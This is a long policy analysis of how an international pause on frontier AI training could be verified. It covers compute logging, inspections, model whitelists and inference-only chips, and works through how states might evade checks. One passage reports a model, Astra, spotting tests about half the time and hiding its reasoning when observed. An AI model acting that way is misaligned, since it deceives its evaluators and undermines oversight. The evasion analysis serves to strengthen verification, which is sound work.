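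In a second method, the operator of a data centre logs each job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and the verifier re-runs a random sample on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If 1% of the entries were false and each check reliably exposed a false entry, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, the same inference job can give slightly different results each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation.

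A log can also be accurate but incomplete, so the operator has to show that any computing time missing from it is too little to hide a forbidden run. This is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms*, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier has to decide whether the extra operations were really repeated calculations.

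Readings of electricity use and network traffic could help inspectors detect training. Inspectors would first get temporary access to a company's code, watch it run approved services, and record the normal readings. They would need to see the code again only if the readings changed. According to *Mechanisms*, without this baseline a determined state could disguise training at a cost it could afford. In earlier experiments, researchers identified computing jobs from such readings fairly well, but it would be much harder to detect training that a hostile government was trying to hide.

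On-site inspectors would support all of these methods by counting chips and checking that nobody had changed the cables or sensors. They could also read the code, which needs little new technology but exposes the company's secrets. Permanent inspection is already routine in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

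### Which tools are ready?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time | Does it require access to code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | No |
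| Power and network readings compared with approved work | High | Under 2 years | Temporarily |
| Re-running recorded work | Medium | 1–5 years | Yes, on a trusted cluster |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip that monitors or restricts its work | Medium | 2–5 years | Depends on the design |
| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year | No |

These are rough estimates of how long development would take. The paper was written in November 2024, and a tool that was "under 1 year" away then will still be that far away if nobody has started building it. Manufacturing would add more time: *Mechanisms* estimated that producing sensors for a few million chips could take many months or a couple of years, and Epoch now counts about 20 million chips.

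Later papers report little progress on some of the most important tools. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance in controls built into chips, and their best estimate was still that these would take two to five years. They were more hopeful that owners could add controls to existing chips within one to two years, if authorities were already tracking the chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre owners can use to monitor their chips, including their location, but an owner who wanted to hide chips could choose not to install it. *How to Catch a GPU* says that researchers still have to work out the details of supervision and reduce its cost.

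Baker and colleagues are more confident about methods that rely on people. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start with relatively little preparation, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They conclude that it will probably be possible to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. That work includes developing suitable network monitors and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small clusters that rival states can jointly secure. They recommend trial programmes in which experts try to defeat the equipment before a treaty depends on it.

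If a pause began today, the practical choice for the largest sites would be inspectors, cameras and limits on links, with whistleblowers as a further check. These measures might be enough to detect a new frontier training run, but not to enforce the lower limits in the MIRI draft.

### Switching off chips that nobody can check

The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* and the MIRI draft have the same fallback. If the inspectorate decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Inspectors could do this by measuring the building's electricity use or by verifying that the owner has disconnected the chips.

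With this rule, a pause would not have to wait for better tools. Chip owners and everyone who uses their services would bear the cost of any delay. Neither draft estimates that cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. If all 20.2 million frontier chips cost that much, they would be worth about $630 billion in total. If they last four years, leaving them all idle would waste about $158 billion of equipment a year.

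| Share of chips switched off | Tools arrive after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $79 billion | $158 billion |
| 90% | $36 billion | $142 billion | $284 billion |

Real prices vary a lot, and the table leaves out the value of the lost services, which could well be larger. The bottom row is plausible, since the AI Futures Project expects that unprepared governments might have to shut down the large majority of their chips. Limits on links could considerably reduce the number shut down by letting many chips return to text inference. With half the chips off, every month of delay would waste $6 billion to $7 billion, so it would be worth spending a lot on these tools before a pause begins.

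Rival governments may also disagree about when the rule applies. In the MIRI draft, the technical body assesses whether the checks are good enough, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Read literally, this would let each country block an order to switch off its own chips. Negotiators could instead require approval from both countries' inspectors before any large site keeps running, as the draft already does for supervised training. But then either government could shut down the other's services by claiming to doubt the checks. A list of technical tests agreed in advance would leave less room for both kinds of abuse.

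### What would inspectors learn?

The main security objection is that a good check on a chip's work may also reveal secrets. An inspector with access to code might learn a company's training methods, and someone who copied a model's weights could run the model elsewhere. Data centres also hold users' private information and, in some cases, military secrets. A pause would make some thefts more damaging, because a stolen frontier model would keep its value for years if nobody could train a better one. Baker and colleagues accept that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and give too much power to whoever controls the verification.

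They reply that verifiers need to know whether the operator followed the rules but do not need the underlying data. A trusted cluster could re-run a job and report only whether the result matched the log. Both governments would examine the cluster's hardware and guard the building. A network monitor could also analyse traffic while keeping the contents confidential. Where inspectors had to read code, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they could live on site and have limited communication with their home country.

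The reply is reasonable, but the tools that would protect secrets best are among the least ready. In the first year or two, inspectors would often have to choose between reading code, which reveals a lot, and slowing links or switching chips off, which restricts what the owner can do. One solution would be to let each operator choose. A cloud company might agree to more inspection to keep its video services running, while a developer with valuable methods might prefer slower links to keep its code private.

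Arms control is only a partial model for checking how chips are used. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile factories from outside for thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. This let them do their job without seeing the factories' other secrets, because a missile is too large to carry out unnoticed. Inspectors outside a data centre could tell whether chips were coming or going, but would learn little about what the chips were computing.

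Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. They may have more than 16 H100-equivalents for purposes unrelated to frontier AI, and even the number of chips they have could be secret. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let these sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, although other members might think this unfair. A complete exemption would be much worse, because each government would then have a legal place to train models where its rival could not inspect them.

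## Which models and machines could stay in use?

A pause that lets people keep using existing AI models is harder to monitor than a complete shutdown, as a reader commenting on *Is a pause enforceable?* objected. If nobody could run AI models at all, a busy AI data centre would itself be evidence of a breach.

A whitelist makes inspection easier. It names the models and machines that people may use, and anything else is forbidden or needs a permit. Inspectors can recognise a listed model by its fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula computes from all the weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different code. If governments listed forbidden models instead, a developer could escape the list by altering one weight, and a model trained in secret would never appear on it. Neither model would match a whitelist. Inspectors would still need re-runs or similar checks to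 confirm which model the chips were running.

The proposals disagree about whether people should be limited to running models on an approved list. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans training and lets people run any existing model. Its whitelist covers only the techniques that developers may use in supervised training. Holliday told Nautilus that chips under the hardwired pause could be set up to run only approved models that had passed safety standards.

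*The Closing Window* justifies the more lenient approach on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, so running them can stay legal. If dangerous ones existed, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or confirm that chips ran only approved models. The assumption about existing systems looks less secure than it did when MIRI wrote its draft. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI found Astra extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Skill at hacking doesn't prove that a model is catastrophically dangerous, but it is a good reason to have a list of approved models from which governments can remove one.

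### Four tests for admitting a model

Nobody could examine every existing model in the first week, so the first approvals would have to be provisional. Governments could approve models based on their training date, release date, size or the result of a safety review.

| Test | Usable on the first day? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before a cut-off date | Yes, if developers have deposited fingerprints by then | Admits powerful models that nobody outside the company has tested |
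| Released before a cut-off date | Yes | Encourages companies to rush releases |
| Below a certain size | Partly: inspectors can count weights, but the weights do not show how many FLOP went into training | Small models become more capable as methods improve |
| Passed a safety review | No | Reviews take time, and a model may behave differently when tested |

A model's weights carry no reliable date, so it is hard to prove afterwards when the model was trained. Developers could solve this by depositing, by the cut-off, a fingerprint of every finished model, which is a short code computed from its weights. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, and a model trained later could not match it. But a fingerprint proves only that the model existed by then, and its history may be unknown. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000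 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site. For more than 40% of them, it found no public indication of which chips were used in training.

A release date is easier to establish, since customers and journalists notice a new model. But if companies knew the cutoff date in advance, they would hurry to release whatever they had. Governments could avoid this by announcing a cutoff date that had already passed.

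A size limit works better as a way to exempt small models from registration than as a test of whether a model is safe. There are far too many small models for a technical body to register each one, and the MIRI draft already leaves small training runs unsupervised. The limit would have to fall as methods improved.

Only a safety review addresses the danger directly, but current reviews are unreliable. According to Rodriguez, Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. If a model had to clearly pass a review to stay in use, Astra would presumably have to go offline on the first day of a pause.

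The most workable first list of models that could stay in use would probably include those released before a past date, identified by their fingerprints, with a general exemption for small models. Reviewers could then work through the list, starting with the most capable models, and recommend which to remove.

### An unreleased model, a security fix, a customised version and an open one

Suppose a company finishes training a model a week before the pause but has not yet released it. A rule based on training dates would allow the model, while a rule based on release dates would ban it. The company would argue that a ban would not prevent any training. But Barnett and colleagues point out that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference. A finished model that no outsider has tested therefore calls for more caution about its use.

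Leaving the model off the first list is safer, provided the ban also covers the company's own staff, who could otherwise use it to speed up their research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed something similar for ordinary times in his essay of 30 November. Companies would assess a model's risks before using it internally as well as before selling it, and a regulator could ban its release. During a pause, inspectors could keep the weights on a disconnected machine under both governments' seals while reviewers tested a copy. Even if the tests went well, Beijing would have a reason to block an American model that was better than anything China had.

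A permitted model may need retraining to fix a security flaw. For example, attackers might discover a phrase that makes the model reveal customers' data. The company may be able to filter out the phrase or change the model's standing instructions, neither of which counts as training under the MIRI draft. If neither works, it has to retrain the model slightly. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a fix that uses 100 million tokens on a model with a trillion weights needs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the amount at which the draft requires approval.

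The fix would therefore be legal under the training limits, but the repaired model would have a new fingerprint and would no longer match the list. Waiting weeks for approval would leave customers exposed. One solution would be to admit urgent repairs immediately for thirty days, as the draft's emergency rule does for changes to the training thresholds, while testers compare the old and new versions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes such a check, which looks for unexplained gains in capability. The cumulative FLOP limit needed anyway for later training would also stop a company from presenting a long series of improvements as repairs.

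Customised models are a problem mainly because there are so many of them. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on the firm's own contracts. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the draft's approval limit. The technical body could not review thousands of such versions one by one.

It could instead approve a class of changes. Many customers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set, called an adapter, that runs alongside them. Inspectors could check the original model's fingerprint as usual and allow any adapter below a certain size. But a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, so approving the original does not make every version safe. The company that hosts the model could test customised versions and record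 who ordered them.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because anyone can download and copy them. Leaving one off the list would remove it from the large registered data centres, where most computing takes place, but not from private machines.

A chip census good enough to prevent secret training may be far too incomplete to prevent secret inference. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that he and his co-authors on the hardwired pause think governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate is lower, at 98.5%. Of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, 0.1% is about 20,000. A hidden group of that size would need about two years for an Astra-sized training run. But eight H100s have enough memory for a trillion weights compressed to four bits each, so the same chips could run about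 2,500 copies of a large open model. *The Closing Window* concludes that containing dangerous models after their creation may be prohibitively difficult, since inspectors would have to find even small clusters.

### Which machines need a permit?

A list of machines has to separate hardware that could train a frontier model from hardware that only uses similar chips. The MIRI draft separates them by computing power alone, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The table uses the earlier assumption that training achieves 40% of a chip's nominal speed.

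| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card | About a third | 24 years | 120,000 years |
| University cluster of 32 H100s | 32 | 3 months | 1,200 years |
| El Capitan, a US government supercomputer | About 44,000 | 1.6 hours | 11 months |

**Individual consumer graphics cards** can safely stay in use. Under the draft's formula, about 48 RTX 4090s equal 16 H100s, and hardly any household has that many. The rule could still apply to a large gaming café, because the draft adds together all chips in the same place. A sensible list would exempt cards in ordinary gaming computers and require sellers to report bulk purchases.

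**Small university clusters** are too slow to build a frontier model, but 32 H100s could reach the draft's limit for modifying an existing model in three months. The clusters are also large enough for research on new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Universities could keep their clusters running until supervised sites had room for the chips, if they declared the clusters and logged their work.

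**Scientific supercomputers** cannot have a general exemption. The MIRI draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that need supervision. Supercomputers traditionally did high-precision arithmetic for weather forecasts and physics, but *Ride the Wave* describes how hardware has moved towards the lower precision that AI uses. It adds that governments increasingly treat scientific supercomputers and AI clouds as one strategic resource. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, could train a model of Astra's size in under a year.

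The slow links that could keep ordinary data centres from training AI would also make many scientific simulations unworkable, since these need constant communication across the whole machine. Inspectors would instead have to approve the programs that a supercomputer runs. Such approval is reasonable for a weather service, which uses the same few programs every day. A nuclear weapons laboratory would be very reluctant to show its programs to foreign inspectors, and might have to move its work to processors that are poor at AI.

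**Existing inference-oriented chips** should not qualify just because they are labeled that way. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes Google's sixth-generation chip as focused on inference, but the MIRI draft would still require supervision for a cluster of 32 of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as inference designs, but cites a blog post on using Inferentia for training. Some chips may be unsuitable for training because they can only perform operations in a fixed order. A cautious list would treat a design as capable of training until experts have tried to train on it and failed.

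### Scientific preserves

A strict ban on training would stop some useful research along with the dangerous kind. Mint, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, suggests that adequate cooperation could allow "internationally governed scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for work that they declare and carry out transparently.

Access to a preserve might work as in the MIRI draft, where the United States and China jointly approve supervised training runs. The draft also lets the technical body halt a run if the model shows worrying abilities. A hospital group could use this procedure to train a model that reads scans, then publish its method so that others could check its work.

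Keeping each preserve small is the main safeguard against misuse. A preserve with 1,000 H100s would take 40 years to complete an Astra-sized training run. Several small preserves would therefore be safer than a large one, particularly if the host country might seize the chips. Small preserves would be less useful for studying the safety of the largest models, which may need more computing power in one place.

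Transparency also creates a risk. If researchers publish a better way to train medical models, somebody may apply it to a general-purpose model on a hidden cluster. The inspectors would need the power to keep some results confidential, even though the preserves are supposed to be open.

### Who keeps the lists?

The technical body that keeps the MIRI draft's list of training techniques could also keep the lists of models and machines, subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes. To get a model listed, an applicant would submit the model's fingerprint and records of how it was trained, and give testers access to it. For a machine, the applicant would submit the design and let engineers try to misuse the machine.

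Vetoes would slow additions, which is tolerable, but they could also keep a dangerous model in use, because each government could protect its own companies by vetoing removals. A better rule would let either government suspend a model for thirty days and require both to agree before it came back. To discourage malicious suspensions, a government that suspended a model could be required to publish its evidence or compensate the owner if tests found nothing.

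Removing a model from use can be very disruptive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic noted that others could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. If this happened during a pause, inspectors would need to test every similar model before deciding which to remove. Hospitals and other essential users would also need an approved substitute ready.

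Future chips might enforce the lists themselves. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant chips whose rules governments could set and update jointly through a secure cryptographic procedure. A chip could, for example, reject any new list that lacked both governments' digital signatures. If the governments disagreed, the old list would stay in force, so the design would need a separate way to allow emergency suspensions.

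The meaning of "provisional" depends on what happens when a deadline passes. If unreviewed entries expired automatically, a shortage of testers could shut down popular services, but if they renewed automatically, governments might never finish the reviews. A reasonable compromise would give the most capable models a deadline of some months, with one extension, and let small models stay unless somebody raised a concern. A model would become a regular entry after its review. A training-capable machine outside a preserve would stay provisional until its owner replaced it.

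### Could a permitted model do the forbidden research?

Inference can be harmful if a permitted model can invent better training methods or design better chips. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning in June that AI systems might design, train and improve their own successors within two years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models that can do such research would require controls on inference, which are more invasive than their draft's controls on training.

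Holliday replies that inference-only chips prevent training whether a person or a model attempts it. This blocks the last step of self-improvement on those chips, but a model could still use the pause to develop methods for someone to use afterwards or on hidden hardware. The need for experiments would slow it down. Many ideas that work in small trials fail at larger scale, and *Verifying Restrictions* cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A model could therefore propose thousands of methods without being able to tell which would improve a frontier system.

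Inspectors could also restrict how companies use permitted models. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and monitor how much inference a company does for itself. Agents would not be allowed to start training runs or authorise new deployments. Monitoring AI agents closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

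These measures are promising at large companies, where a research programme would involve many agents and long jobs. They are much weaker against an open model running on a few private chips. The objection is therefore serious for a long pause, and it becomes more serious as the models on the list become more capable. It also gives governments a reason to set an early cut-off date, even if that excludes some useful systems.

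### Would the list create a monopoly?

A closed list would protect its members from new competitors while the pause lasted. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation kept them from exploiting their market power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any AI rules to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or slowing the spread of existing AI.

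Critics already suspect that companies have commercial reasons for supporting restraint. Fudan University points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before its June call for a slowdown. According to UA.News, it listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Amodei published his proposals for federal law eleven days later. The timing does not establish a motive, and he also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which presumably hurts its business. But a company that benefits from a closed list should not help decide who gets onto it.

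Some competition would remain, because several developers would have models on the first list and could compete on price, speed and customer service. Any company with suitable chips could offer the listed open models, which would limit what the owners of slightly better closed models could charge. New companies could also train specialised models within the legal limits.

If one closed model were far better than the rest, governments could cap its price or require its owner to license it to other companies. Licensing would create more competition, but it would also put the weights in more data centres, giving thieves more chances to steal them. A price cap would avoid that risk, but regulators would have to estimate a fair price for a product with no close substitute. They could start with the price before the pause and lower it as chips became cheaper to run.

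## What is an inference-only chip, and how far does it prevent training?

Inspectors would have much less to check if the chips that ran permitted models could not train new ones. The hardwired pause relies on such inference-only chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe them in Mint as chips that "cannot be practically used for training new frontier models". This is a weaker standard than making training impossible. A chip that could train a toy model would still meet it, as long as nobody could gather enough of these chips to train a successor to GPT-6 Astra in a reasonable time.

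Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires and inference does not. The strength of that restriction would depend on the chip's design. Some chips already sold for inference would probably fail the standard. The existing chip that most firmly prevents training runs a model about a hundredth the size of a frontier model.

### What training needs that inference does not

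A language model's weights are arranged in layers. During inference, the chip passes numbers through the layers once for every token, from the first layer to the last. At each layer, it reads the weights and multiplies the numbers by them. It can discard most intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them.

Training starts with the same forward pass as inference. Software then compares the output with the desired one and works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in this backward pass.

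A programmable chip that blocks only the backward calculation is hard to build, because that calculation consists mostly of the same kinds of multiplication as inference, arranged differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of blocking it through approved software as low, estimates that development would take 2 to 15 years, and warns that the approach may be impossible.

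Training and inference differ more clearly in how much memory they need. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so it just fits into the 80 gigabytes of a single H100. For training, developers usually allow 16 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the working copy of the weight, and two hold its correction from the backward pass. The other twelve hold a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. For the same model, that comes to 70 billion × 16 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes, which would fill 14 H100s. Training also needs space for intermediate results, which the chips have to keep until the backward pass has used them.

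Training also needs memory that the chip can rewrite, whereas a chip that runs one finished model only has to read its weights.

Finally, training needs fast connections across thousands of chips, while efficient inference, according to *Mechanisms*, needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips.

That was a fair description in 2024, but newer inference systems are much larger. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes pods of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, which Google makes for inference. The chips need to be linked because many recent models consist of specialised parts called experts, and chips that hold different experts have to exchange data for every token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a system of 2,048 of OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chips has 432 terabytes of memory. That is ample room to train a model with a trillion weights, which takes 16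 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight, before intermediate results. Unless a treaty limits memory and links, they may therefore stop distinguishing inference hardware from training hardware.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference has two phases with different demands. The chips first read the whole prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that the writing phase takes little computation but a lot of memory, while mainstream GPUs have a lot of computing power relative to their memory.

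A chip built only to generate answers is a natural starting point for an inference-only design, because its limited arithmetic would slow training. But a chip is also needed to process the prompts. *Tools For The Job*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes systems that split this work between two types of chip. Nvidia pairs its GPUs with Groq chips, AMD pairs its GPUs with Cerebras chips, and Amazon pairs its own Trainium chips with Cerebras chips. In all three systems, the GPU or Trainium chip processes the prompt, and that chip can also train models.

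If governments hardwired a pause by replacing only the chips used for writing answers, data centres would keep large numbers of training-capable chips for reading prompts. Replacing those too would require a chip that is good at the parallel arithmetic of prompt reading but bad at training, which is harder to design because prompt reading and training are so similar.

### Three degrees of exclusion

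Designs differ mainly in how much the owner can change after buying the chip. The owner of a programmable chip can load any model that fits. The owner of a fixed-architecture chip can load new weights but cannot change the model's size or structure. In the most restrictive design, the factory builds the weights into the chip.

| Chip and maker | Process | Power per chip or card | Speed | Models it can run | Can the owner change the weights? |
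|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation LPU (Groq) | 14 nm | – | About 600 tokens/s per user on Llama 3.1 8B | Any that fits across enough chips | Yes |
| Inferentia2 (Amazon) | – | – | 190 trillion 16-bit operations/s † | Any that fits across enough chips | Yes |
| TPU 8i (Google) | – | – | – | Any that fits across enough chips | Yes |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | – | 700 W † | 3,400 trillion 8-bit operations/s † | Any that fits across enough chips | Yes |
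| Smaller design (Exstill) | 5 nm class ‡ | Up to 125 W ‡ | 19,921 tokens/s for each of 12 users ‡ | One architecture with 1.7 billion weights | Yes |
| Larger design (Exstill) | 5 nm class ‡ | Up to 150 W ‡ | 13,998 tokens/s for each of 4 users ‡ | One architecture with 4 billion weights | Yes |
| HC1 (Taalas) | 6 nm † | About 200 W † | About 17,000 tokens/s per user † | Llama 3.1 8B only | No, apart from a small adapter |

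† Reported by the maker. ‡ Estimated by the maker for a chip that does not yet exist. Dashes mark missing figures.

**Programmable chips** do the least to prevent training. Groq's first chip has only about 230 megabytes of memory, all on the chip. Running the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes about 300 of these chips, and training it at 16 bytes per weight would take nearly 5,000. That makes training expensive, but a government with enough chips could still do it. Nvidia has since built Groq's technology into its own range, and NVIDIA (2026) presents the Groq 3 LPX as an inference accelerator for fast responses and long contexts. Google has tripled the fast on-chip memory from 128 megabytes on its previous chip, Ironwood, to 384 on the TPU 8i. Both companies are trying to speed up inference and have no commercial reason to make training harder.

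Jalapeño shows that a chip labeled "inference" may still be able to train models. Tom's Hardware notes that its 4-bit number format may not be precise enough for training. But the chip can also do 3.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and *Mechanisms* cites large models that developers have trained at 8 bits. If Jalapeño could perform the backward calculation at 40% of its 8-bit speed, about 30,000 chips would finish an Astra-sized run in five months. Nobody has shown that the chip can do this, but a treaty would require evidence ruling it out.

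**A fixed architecture** is a stronger barrier. The start-up Exstill has designed chips whose circuits perform the calculations of one particular model structure, with the weights and the users' conversations stored beside them. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, say the smaller design would use 690 times less energy per token than an Nvidia B300 serving the same twelve users. They measured the B300's energy use but estimated their own chip's from detailed circuit simulations, since no factory has made it yet. They think better software could roughly halve the gap.

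The chip is designed for cheap, fast inference rather than arms control, but the same design choices would hinder training. Its circuits perform only the forward pass of one architecture, and it does not use external memory while generating tokens. Training a model of 1.7 billion weights in the usual way takes about 27 gigabytes of memory, far more than would fit on the chip. Somebody would have to calculate the changes to the weights elsewhere and then load the new weights onto the chip.

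Loadable weights have both advantages and risks for a pause. A company could fix a security flaw by loading new weights, without replacing hardware. Manohararajah and Thangarasa use the same architecture for four jobs, including screening prompts and financial reasoning, by changing only the weights. But the chip would also run a model trained in secret if the model had the right structure, so inspectors would still need to check which weights the owner had loaded.

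**Built-in weights** prevent training most firmly. Taalas, the Toronto company mentioned at the start, uses memory that is permanently fixed at the factory. According to AI Central, its chief executive says a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. The owner cannot rewrite the built-in model, and so cannot train a new one on the chip.

The HC1 does have some rewritable memory, which holds the current conversation. It also holds small adapters that fine-tune the model, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). An adapter usually has well under 1% as many weights as the model, so it cannot turn an old model into an entirely new one, but it can still remove the model's refusals. Any larger change requires a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's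 the Bet* (2026).

AI Central reports that Taalas has to alter only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers to make a version for a new model, and that the company claims it can ship cards about two months after receiving the model's weights. Inspectors would therefore have to check the weights at the factory to stop anyone from ordering chips for a model that no government had approved.

### Could makers turn today's chips into a credible design?

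Owners could probably train on some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, so *Mechanisms* concludes that designers would have to deliberately make a chip inefficient at training for it to be a credible inference-only chip.

In its summary of methods, the paper estimates that such a chip would take one to four years, with medium feasibility. It is more cautious later, saying that development and testing would take at least two years and probably more, that mass production would add more time, and that the task may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". The main worry is that the design has to resist future training methods as well as present ones, including any that researchers might develop specifically for these chips.

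How well an inference-only chip prevents training depends largely on who is trying to cheat. Some inference chips perform operations in a fixed order and lack those needed for the backward calculation in training. *Mechanisms* suggests that this could be good enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less capable than states and their employees may report violations. A determined government might approximate the missing operations or have other chips perform them, so the same chip could be too weak for a treaty between rivals.

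Recent experience suggests the design stage could be shorter than in the past. OpenAI went from the first code for its Jalapeño chip to a factory-ready design in nine months, and from concept to public unveiling in less than two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says getting from first code to factory-ready design used to take 18 months to two years, and credits AI tools for much of the time saved.

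But OpenAI only had to show that its chip was good at inference, which is fairly easy to measure. The makers of a treaty chip would also have to convince two suspicious governments that it was bad at training. If the testers found a way round the restrictions, the engineers would have to revise the design and have new samples made. The lower end of the one-to-four-year range now looks more plausible for a working chip, but not for one that both governments trust.

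### How much reinforcement learning could these chips do?

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that consists partly of inference. The model first attempts a task, often many times, which is ordinary inference. Only the later adjustment of the weights needs the backward calculation, so an evader could run the attempts on legal inference-only chips and save scarce training-capable chips for the adjustments.

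A rough calculation shows how much this might help. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. Chips are also less efficient at inference. In an example from *Mechanisms*, they reach 20% of their nominal speed in inference and 40% in training. Developers may also discard many attempts, for instance when all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, since these teach the model little.

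| Share of attempts used for training | Inference's share of total chip time | Ordinary cluster that 10,000 training-capable chips could match with this help |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 17,000 chips |
| Half | 57% | 23,000 chips |
| One in ten | 87% | 77,000 chips |

The figures in the last column assume an unlimited supply of inference-only chips and no delays in moving data, so they are upper limits. They still matter for the chip census, because inspectors might miss a hidden stock of 10,000 training-capable chips. If its owner also had a large legal inference business, that stock could do as much reinforcement learning as a cluster several times its size.

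The calculation does not apply to a model's first long training run, in which the model learns from existing text and each forward pass feeds directly into a backward pass that needs its intermediate results. Inference-only chips could contribute little to such a run, so they would be more useful for improving an existing model than for building a larger one. A pause that relied on them would still need a separate limit on training after that first run.

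The chip's design also matters. The attempts should come from a recent version of the model, so the inference chips need new weights frequently during training. A programmable chip can load them, and so could Exstill's if the model had the right architecture. The HC1 could run only the version etched into it, apart from changes small enough for an adapter. It could still set practice problems or grade answers for another model, because a grader does not have to change during training.

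Slow links between groups of chips, like those already proposed for the interim period, would help here. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a trillion one-byte weights to a group of chips takes about 28 hours. An evader would have to wait that long for each full update or let the chips work with an outdated model. Adapters are far smaller and would get through quickly, so inspectors should watch especially closely how often a data centre replaces them.

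Holliday's claim that inference-only chips prevent training, whether a person or a model attempts it, is correct in the sense that the chips can't adjust a model's weights. But they could still help someone who has training-capable chips elsewhere to train a model.

### Can built-in weights work for frontier models?

The evidence for the HC1's impressive speed comes almost entirely from Taalas's own tests. The company ran the card in its laboratory, on prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, and also measured Nvidia's B200. The comparison figures for Groq and Cerebras came from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. About three weeks after the launch, AI Central noted that no independent tests of the HC1 had appeared.

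Speed on a small model is also weak evidence of speed on a large one. One HC1 chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one piece, and holds 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. Together they would draw about 25 kilowatts, which is modest for a data centre. But each would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would have to make 125 versions of the two custom layers, and the chips would have to pass results to one another without losing their speed advantage. AI Central calls this a "categorically more difficult engineering challenge" than anything an 8-billion-weight model requires.

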